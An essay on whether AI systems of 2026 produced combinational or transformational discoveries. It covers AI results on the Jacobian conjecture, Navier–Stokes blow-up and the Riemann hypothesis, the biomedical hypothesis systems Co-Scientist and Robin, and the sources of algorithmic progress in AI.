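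An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped test whether a model of orbits had learned Newton's law, considers the disproof a real conceptual advance. According to Zhang Jiaxin's article, he says the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply trying every possibility. He adds that it built on ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make an unexpected leap like Einstein's. By his account, the work goes beyond combinational novelty. Whether it is transformational depends on whether the new abstractions prove useful for other problems.

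The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. For example, the rule

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

is easy to reverse, because one can subtract the square of the second number from the first. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space near each point. Here it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule reverses the first.

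In the summer of 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported that the company's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. In a July "digestion" of the counterexample, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

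Generate and test could work here only if the model's guesses were far better than random. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to seven, have a total of 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ rules to try. But a counterexample removes a belief without supplying a new theory, much as an anomaly does in Kuhn's account. Someone else can explain later why the counterexample works.

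### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the equations sometimes "blow up", meaning that the fluid speed they predict becomes infinite at some points. Scientific American describes the equations as fatally flawed, because infinite speeds cannot occur in nature. The flaw matters less to physicists than that description suggests, because they already knew that the equations treat a fluid as continuous and stop applying at the scale of molecules.

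Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described the progress he and Alpöge had made towards a similar result, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Their work builds on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

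The dispute matters for judging how new the result is, as well as who deserves credit. AlphaEvolve did much better after just being told how good an answer was possible, and knowing that experts consider a method promising could be an even bigger hint. If OpenAI had no such hint, its model did more of the discovery. In either case, the question had been famous for decades and the possible answers were clear.

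### Walking along the edges

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. Both are about linear programming, which can be used to find, for example, the most profitable mix of bread and cake a bakery can make with limited flour and oven time. The possible mixes form a shape with flat sides, and a best mix lies at one of its corners. With thousands of products, the shape has thousands of dimensions.

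Efficient methods for finding the best corner have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they need depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. OpenAI's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means its number of steps grows at most polynomially with the number of variables and constraints, regardless of how many digits the numbers have.

The other result concerns the simplex method, a popular technique that moves along the edges of the shape from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the shortest route between two corners never takes more steps than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. For a cube the limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the number of steps between opposite corners. Francisco Santos disproved that exact limit in 2010, but a looser one, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, remained possible. OpenAI's disproof rules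 out the looser limit too.

In some shapes, then, no method that only walks along edges can be efficient, because even the shortest route is too long. Researchers had spent decades looking for a rule that would make the simplex method fast in every case, and they now know that none exists. The new algorithm has to do something other than walk along the edges of the original shape. This result changes what researchers can reasonably look for, but they did not need a new idea of what an algorithm could be, because they already had efficient methods that cut through the interior.

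### Two thirds of the zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s can be a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. Mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which this sum does not settle down. The places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, the hypothesis places every zero on the critical line, where the real part of s is ½.

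Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis means the primes never stray too far from their expected pattern. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that for numbers up to x, this error never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

The first major AI result on the Riemann hypothesis came in August 2026. Anthropic reports that it was an unintended by-product of asking Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Mathematicians had already proved that slightly more than 5/12 of the zeros, about 42%, lie on the critical line. Claude's proof raised this to slightly more than two thirds. Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then checked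 the proof.

Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, shows how close people had been to finding the proof. Its two key ingredients have been known for more than two decades. Enrico Bombieri was lecturing on one of them, his own, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in spring 2000. That same semester, Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu finished a paper there that used the other.

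In Ye's version, the first ingredient in effect gives every simple zero on the line (one that occurs only once) a cost of at least 1, and every other zero a cost of at least 2. The second shows that N zeros cost at most about 1.3275N in total. If n of them are simple and on the line, then

n + 2(N − n) ≤ 1.3275N

and so n is at least 0.6725N, or about 67% of the zeros.

This is a very clear case of combinational novelty, and it shows that combination can be hard. The ingredients were in the same building in 2000, but experts on the zeta function did not combine them for 26 years.

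### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In August, Scientific American wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of proofs, including work on a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. TechSpot reports that Tao called that work the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof found with an unreleased version of Claude.

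The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. It consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files passed Lean's kernel and that the final theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same result.

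#### How it works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three parts. The first and hardest gives an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above this limit. A zero with real part 0.6, for instance, would make the sums up to x reach roughly x^0.6, while the first part keeps them below, say, x^0.51 over long stretches of numbers. At x = 10¹⁰⁰, those two values are 10⁶⁰ and 10⁵¹. The third part uses a symmetry that Riemann knew, in which every zero to the left of the line has a mirror image to the right. If there are no zeros on the right, there are therefore none on the left.

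The first part develops an old analogy. Whole numbers behave in many ways like polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite set of numbers, and mathematicians proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for that setting in the twentieth century. Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler argument. To limit how many points a curve has, he built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted in this way. If it is zero m times over at each of N points, then

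m × N ≤ d

so N is at most d/m. The larger the multiplicity m is for a given degree, the better the limit.

Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers because it depends on differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift serves as one more unit of multiplicity. For sums over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need around a thousand. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

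Stepanov's argument, theta lifts and the analogy all existed before. Using them together is combinational, but a chain of lifts that grows with the size of the problem seems to be more than that. It uses an old tool in a way that, as far as anyone has shown, is new.

#### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis, and had studied any tool that might help. By his account, he directed the project towards combining two quite different ideas from a simpler problem and steered it to the right analogous setting. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages.

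So the proof does not show that AI can do without practitioner experience, because Alpöge supplied a great deal of it. It does show that the person with this experience need not have most of the technical ideas, or even follow all of them at the time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether the proof qualifies for its prize. Its president says that the rules date from before AI, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

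### Can a proof that nobody has read change a field?

A person reading one line per second without a break would need 197 days to read the original proof. A version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge dismissed it as "slop". Kevin Buzzard, a British mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said soon after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also quotes Buzzard's remark.

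The proof soon became much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 300,000 lines, and an even more compact one of about 76,000. Both prove the same theorems. Explanations for human readers have also appeared, but they are incomplete:

- Rubinstein directed several AI systems in writing a 265-page guide for the zeta function. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.
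- Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps it takes on trust, according to McBurnett.
- Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of the key arithmetic bound.

People can therefore already follow much of the argument from the main estimate to the Riemann hypothesis, which is the more familiar part. The ideas most likely to change number theory are in the estimate itself, and human accounts of it still rely on Lean.

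A 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, made public at about the same time, is a separate attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, written for people to read. He says that he did not use AI, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026). McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the manuscript into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the manuscript does not prove the hypothesis because the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to it. Alpöge's files do prove the hypothesis, but they are almost impossible to read.

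#### One idea that people have absorbed

At least one idea from the project is already in readable form. In 1980 Pierre Deligne published a generalisation of the finite counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge sketched a new proof of it in a footnote to his announcement, and someone posted a longer, AI-generated account. Dingxin Zhang's *On an elementary proof of Weil II* (2026), dated two days after the announcement, rewrites the core of the argument in five pages.

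In the simplest case, the aim is to show that a certain number α has size at most q^½, where q is the size of the finite set. The proof first takes n copies of the problem and shows something weaker,

|α|ⁿ ≤ q^((n + 3)/2)

Taking the nth root gives |α| ≤ q^(½ + 3/(2n)). The unwanted term 3/(2n) is 0.15 for ten copies and 0.0015 for a thousand, and it approaches zero as n grows.

All three earlier proofs of the theorem also relied on this trick. The new part is an easy way to get the weaker bound by linking the copies in a chain, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ and so on. With ten copies, the chain improves on the obvious bound by a factor of q^4.5, while five separate pairs would gain only q^2.5, which is not enough. Proving that the chain works takes about a page of standard Fourier analysis.

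A mathematician can learn this idea in an afternoon and try it on other problems, but it is a small idea. Zhang's argument still needs most of the advanced theory that Deligne's theorem has always required. It is also unclear how much of the idea came from Claude and how much from Alpöge.

#### Using a theorem and understanding it

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it is true, so a certificate from Lean serves this purpose as well as an explanation would. According to Yates, hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis, and all of their conclusions now hold.

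By contrast, someone has to understand a concept to apply it to a new problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians accepted the theorem but learned little from the cases about why four colours are enough. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis stayed unreadable, mathematicians could likewise accept it and learn little about why the hypothesis is true.

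That seems unlikely here, because the proof is already getting shorter and does not consist mainly of separate cases. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance, and that AI will produce proofs faster than people can check or write them up. He most values the final stage, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises his view that AI is already strong at generating proofs and is getting better at verifying them, but that exposition, publication and the final form still need sustained human work.

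People may therefore learn the new concepts in a proof some time after they learn the theorem, as grandmasters learned AlphaZero's chess ideas only after researchers had extracted them. If AI systems do much of the later research in number theory, they could reuse a method that no mathematician has fully understood, which would change how research in the field is done before the method appears in textbooks.

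### Did these results transform mathematics?

If a transformational idea has to change an accepted assumption, open up new results and influence later research, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does surprisingly badly on the first requirement, because most number theorists already believed the hypothesis. In the graph that Schapiro and colleagues use, the hypothesis worked like an axiom that supported hundreds of other results. The proof turns it into a rule that follows from the ordinary axioms of mathematics and leaves those results in place. A disproof would have been far more disruptive. If the proof transforms number theory, it will do so through its methods.

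The disproofs changed more beliefs, but mathematicians had already labelled each of these beliefs a conjecture, meaning it might be false. Kekulé's contemporaries assumed that carbon atoms form open chains and had not labelled this a conjecture. It is easier to test an assumption that a field has written down as an open question than to notice one that nobody has questioned.

New results have followed quickly. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method behind the Riemann proof to families of number systems, though its version depends on three published theorems that the company has not formalised. For the August result, *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri and a paper by Knausgård that raises the share of simple zeros on the line to 67.35%.

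It is too early to say much about the lasting influence of these results. Hundreds of mathematicians came when the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the Riemann proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). That is good evidence of interest, but follow-up work so far consists mostly of checking, shortening and explaining. Chains of theta lifts are the best candidate for a transformational idea among these results. They will have a strong claim to be one if number theorists start using them on problems unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis.

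### Which "cannot" claims survive?

These results show that AI systems can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written, since no text contained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They also show that AI systems can solve problems needing deep mathematical insight, unless "deep" is redefined to exclude problems that machines have solved. They count heavily against any claim that all discovery requires a body. They count equally against the claim that it requires consciousness, except for people who think the models are conscious.

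Several of the more careful arguments are consistent with these results. Zahavy limited his claim about bodies to the physical sciences. Sutton had already treated mathematics as a field where a system can have a goal of its own, and the models in question learned from far more than imitation. Collins listed mathematical problems among the closed spaces where he expects computers to do well. Franceschelli and Musolesi said they would recognise transformational creativity in something like a new non-Euclidean geometry, and none of these results is a new geometry.

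The problems also had two features that make discovery easier for a machine. First, people had already posed the questions, often many decades earlier, and agreed that they were important. Second, a proof or counterexample could be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Claude's August result is a partial exception to the first feature, since nobody had asked for a better limit on the share of zeros, and Claude recognised that something it had found on the way was worth a paper. But mathematicians had been improving that limit for decades, so the value of a better one was easy to see.

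When a problem is really hard, Alpöge takes it as a sign that mathematicians have not yet found the right concepts and that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". McBurnett, who quotes this, connects it to an old saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest write definitions. The AI results of 2026 are mostly theorems. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition is fruitful. Mathematicians usually find that out by working with the definition for years.

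## What changes when discovery needs physical experiments?

Lean can check a proof without a physical experiment, but a claim about cells or planets needs measurements, which take time and money and can be wrong. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

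This severely limits generate and test. If one proposal in 100,000 is a real discovery, 15 tests have only about a 0.015% chance of finding one. For an even chance, about one proposal in 22 would have to be right. A laboratory therefore has to reject most ideas before testing them. It can judge them only by what people already know, so it is most likely to reject ideas that break with existing knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

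### Leukaemia drugs

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Gemini models. They propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the best ones. The agents can search the web, but the ranking still depends on a language model's judgement.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and researchers tested them on cancer cells in the laboratory. Three worked in these tests, but all three already had some evidence behind them. One, binimetinib, had done little in an earlier trial for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet been treated.

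The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and only KIRA6 had much effect. Other scientists had already studied the protein KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia, but not with this drug. KIRA6 halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar and of non-cancerous cells at 180, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. But for two of the four types of leukaemia cell, halving growth took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to treat them would already harm the non-cancerous cells.

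### Stolen virus tails

Another test used a question that José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, had already answered but not published. Some mobile pieces of DNA carry antibiotic-resistance genes and turn up in many species of bacteria. They travel in a shell that needs a tail to enter a bacterium, and they take the tails from viruses. After two days, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA can use tails from many different viruses, which lets them enter more species. Penadés and Costa had found the same thing in their experiments.

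This is like a small knowledge-cutoff test, and it has the same problem of hidden help. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Co-Scientist received the team's research question, introduction and reference list. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* reports that Co-Scientist also received the team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails. The team then thought the pieces could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but later discovered that they can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Co-Scientist may have found the answer because it overlooked the supposed limit. Penadés said that everything it needed had already been published in separate places.

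The answer was therefore combinational, but the experts had taken much longer to reach it. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* reports that Costa thought their thinking had got stuck in a rut. Their experience as practitioners seems to have made the answer harder for them to see, but it was also how they came to the question. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that they had been thinking about the topic for over ten years. Penadés thinks asking the question is the most valuable part, and doesn't know whether a machine can ask a very good one.

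### Robin

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, built a system called Robin that interprets experiments as well as proposing them. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. The work then went as follows:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to swallow more waste.
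2. It reviewed about 400 papers on this idea and proposed 30 drugs. Researchers tested its top five, and one called Y-27632 worked.
3. Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs. Researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug of the same type as Y-27632.

People carried out all the experiments and changed the design of the first. Robin had suggested feeding the cells pieces of photoreceptor, which such cells swallow in a living eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they already had them.

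One paper Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps these cells swallow more. Other scientists had suggested drugs of this type for the wet form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on swallowing. This is combinational novelty again. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse itself does not consider it a "move-37" moment.

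In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues report that Robin later made a less expected proposal, an experimental drug called KL001 that would work by changing the cells' daily rhythm. They believe nobody had proposed this mechanism before, but it fits within what biologists already assume about cells. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both Co-Scientist and Robin as largely straightforward claims that one drug will work for one disease.

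### What counts as data?

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased cells' swallowing of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. Before counting swallowed beads, an analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells and which come from dead cells, clumps or debris, and experts make these choices differently. Robin can run ten analyses and look for agreement, which reduces random differences but doesn't correct a mistake that all ten share.

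Scientists also have to choose what to record. Asimov Press gives the example of William Farr, a physician who mapped deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak. Deaths were most common on low ground, which was close to the polluted Thames, but Farr blamed bad air that he thought collected there. Asimov Press argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted where the next outbreak would be worst, but could not have arrived at the idea of a waterborne microbe.

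Identifying the microbe that causes cholera probably did require microscopes. But the physician John Snow worked out in the 1850s that water spread the disease, without having identified the microbe. One of his methods was to go from house to house asking which company supplied the water. He needed a new measurement, but making it required only a good question and the ability to go and ask it.

### Giving models a laboratory

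Some systems can now make new measurements with little human help. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. It combines language models and automated reasoning with a laboratory robot called Eve, and it can identify a question, recommend an experiment and evaluate the outcome. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes agents that gather new evidence without a robot by running studies with human participants.

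Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that robots run experiments around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but graduate students still have to fix the robots. In *Embodied Science*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that most systems automate only part of research. Those that reason well leave the experiments to people, and most robotic laboratories pursue a goal that someone fixed in advance. If a reaction yields too little product, such a laboratory might change the temperature, but it would not test whether the chemists had misunderstood the reaction.

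*Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback helps in simulated engineering. It compared three ways for a model to work on design tasks, such as making a controller that keeps a machine stable. The model could answer from text alone, write code and see the result after the code had run, or watch a simulation as it ran and stop it if something went wrong.

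On 45 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.0 from text alone and 59.0 when it could run code. On the control-system tasks, a small Qwen model scored 18.0 from text alone, 28.9 when it could run code and 42.9 with live feedback. But on a wider set of 92 tasks, GPT-5.2 scored lower with code (49.4) than from text alone (51.9).

Zhang and colleagues call their method "embodied", but the body is software and the tasks have fixed requirements. The results therefore show that feedback can help a model reach a goal, but not that feedback leads to new assumptions.

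### From equations to predictions

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that AI's most visible contributions to physics have developed in the opposite order from human physics. Ancient astronomers predicted patterns without physical laws. They knew, for example, that 19 years is almost exactly 235 lunar months, so the Moon's phases return to nearly the same dates after that time. Kepler then found equations that fitted the planets, and Newton and Einstein found principles from which such equations follow. AI started with programs such as BACON, which found equations. More recent successes, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for the weather, make excellent predictions without stating a law.

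A predictor like this cannot go through a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because it contains no explicit theory for researchers to lose confidence in. If it makes mistakes, its developers can train it further.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* divides discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. It gives examples of AI producing the first two but finds none of the third. It attributes this gap to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth pursuing rather than to a lack of original ideas, since "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space". The best physicists have a gut feeling for which ideas are promising but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn from. This argument concerns practitioners' experience and research taste rather than the need for a body.

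One proposed remedy is to have AI systems suggest temporary axioms, derive their consequences with algebra software and revise the axioms when they contradict each other or the data. Wiggins would call this transformation, since it is a search among rules.

The historical trend is less consistent than the argument implies. It partly reflects what developers have chosen to build, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's examples of new equations include formulas for particle collisions that language models found more recently than the first version of AlphaFold. The absence of new principles from AI is also weak evidence of a defect specific to AI, because hardly any human physicist has produced one. There may even be no simple, testable revolution left to find in physics, although the paper says it is too early to conclude that.

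### Designing AI for disruptive science

Asimov Press warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions within current theories keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions. An automated research system can most easily judge its own ideas by checking whether they agree with existing science, and a new paradigm would do badly by that standard.

Asimov Press therefore wants developers to work out what makes one paradigm better than another and build systems that aim for it. One candidate is simplicity, which researchers can measure with the minimum description length principle. It favours the theory with the smallest value of

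length of the theory + length of the data when described using the theory

Suppose a table contains 1,000 measurements of ten digits each, or 10,000 digits. If a 50-digit formula predicts the first eight digits of every measurement, only the last two digits of each need to be listed, and the total falls to 50 + 2,000 = 2,050 digits. A theory can shorten the total in this way even if it contradicts everything experts believe.

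Simplicity alone does not show that a theory is true. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a positively charged sphere with electrons scattered through it. His model was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but experiments soon showed it was wrong. The measure also covers only data that someone has recorded, so it would not have led Farr to ask about water companies.

Asimov Press also suggests running groups of AI agents under different conditions, such as small isolated teams and large connected ones, to study what produces new paradigms. Nobody can run this controlled comparison on real scientific institutions. Researchers would still need a way to recognise a new paradigm. Invented worlds would be a good place to start, because their designers know the hidden laws.

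### A body, access to experiments, or faster tests?

None of these cases shows that a discoverer needs a body. Co-Scientist and Robin proposed ideas that passed laboratory tests, although neither could feel or handle anything. People did the physical work and supplied much of the practical skill. The cases also do not refute Zahavy's argument about bodily imagination, because it concerns transformational leaps and none of these ideas was transformational.

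The cases do suggest that discovery needs access to experiments. Robin proposed ripasudil after analysing results from a similar drug, and Snow needed facts that were not in Farr's tables. This access can be indirect, since people ran Robin's experiments and gave it the data. Even systems that only make predictions depend on earlier laboratory work. AlphaFold learned from protein research that cost about $20 billion, according to Quanta Magazine.

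Faster tests allow a system to try more ideas. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues spent months failing to design an experiment to observe a particular quantum state. Krenn then gave the problem to Melvin, a program he had written to search through arrangements of laboratory equipment and calculate what each would do. It found a design overnight, and four years later the experiment worked. Melvin could find new experiments much faster than people, but it couldn't test the existing laws of quantum physics because its calculations assumed them.

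Speed would have helped even less with special relativity. After an experiment in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed carrier of light, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become slightly shorter, which would hide the effect. Einstein dropped the ether in 1905. Asimov Press points out that both theories initially explained the known experiments about equally well, but Einstein's led to far more new results, including E = mc². Repeating those experiments faster would not have shown which theory to prefer. To find out, physicists had to work out what else each theory implied.

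## Does progress in AI depend on transformational ideas?

Most experiments in AI are computer programs, so testing an idea mainly takes time to write the code and computing power to run it. Researchers seldom have to wait for a slow physical process, such as cells growing.

Research on language models proceeds in a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as training a model on easy texts before hard ones, and writes the code for it. They train one small model this way and another in the usual way, then measure which is better at predicting text that neither has seen. They use the result to decide what to try next. If the method keeps working in larger models, a company may use it to train its main model.

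An AI agent doesn't need a body to do AI research, and it can see the consequences of its choices in software. The need for practitioner experience might still be a limit, because someone has to decide which of the many possible experiments should get the computing power.

At OpenAI, people still make most of those decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, but that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what they wrote. Agents have picked up some practitioner knowledge, though. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Failed experiments leave traces in code and logs that an agent can read, while a senior researcher's sense that an idea isn't worth a month of computing leaves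 fewer traces.

### Scale, small improvements and large ideas

Companies have improved language models by spending more on training, by using cheaper computing power and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation. Very roughly, spending and algorithms each account for two fifths of the historical progress, and cheaper computing for one fifth. Algorithms seem to have become more important recently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated.

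Algorithmic progress includes thousands of small adjustments as well as a few large ideas, and researchers have tried to separate their effects. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold.

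They then trained models of several sizes and found that switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer helped more as computing power grew. Including this effect, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from that switch. The figure relies on extrapolating from small models to large ones, but it suggests that a single idea mattered more than all the others they examined.

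The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips, gives a different impression. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. In a classification of the records made with an AI model's help, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0 and techniques invented during the contest for 1.6. These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding.

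Borrowed ideas therefore contributed far more than new ones, although someone had to invent the borrowed ideas first. The contestants invented one method, called Muon, for adjusting a model's parameters that later helped to train large Chinese models.

The contest could also miss the value of ideas that help only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might make training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times more efficient at 10²⁵, so it would look like a minor adjustment in a small test.

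### Was the transformer transformational?

Google researchers introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer largely replaced LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The summary tends to lose details, and the computer cannot process the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999.

In a transformer, each token can draw directly on the others. The model gives every pair of tokens a score for how relevant one is to the other, then converts the scores into weights:

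wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score for token i and wᵢ is its weight. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model mixes information from the three tokens in those proportions, a process called attention. The calculations for different tokens do not have to be done in sequence, so a computer can train on all the tokens in a passage at once.

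There is a good case that the transformer was a transformational idea. Most researchers had assumed that a network for language should process words in order. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors, suspected that attention would be enough without processing words in order, but his father Hans, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical. The change led to new results in language, images and protein structure, and a huge number of researchers have built on it.

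On the other hand, translation systems had used attention since 2014, alongside networks that processed words in order. Other researchers had already built translation systems that processed words in parallel by a different method. The transformer combined attention with several other existing components, and deeper assumptions stayed the same. Researchers still trained a network on examples by making many small changes to its parameters, and still judged it on standard tests. In Schapiro and colleagues' graph, the old design would be a rule that many others depended on, not one of the field's axioms.

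Both descriptions seem right. The transformer changed the space of designs for language networks, while machine learning as a whole kept its assumptions. The ease of testing the idea matters more for automated research. The largest model in the 2017 paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips, and it beat the best earlier systems on a standard translation test. Einstein waited eight years for a comparable sign that the equivalence principle was fruitful. A system that generated and tested many designs could have recognised the transformer's value quickly if the transformer had been among them.

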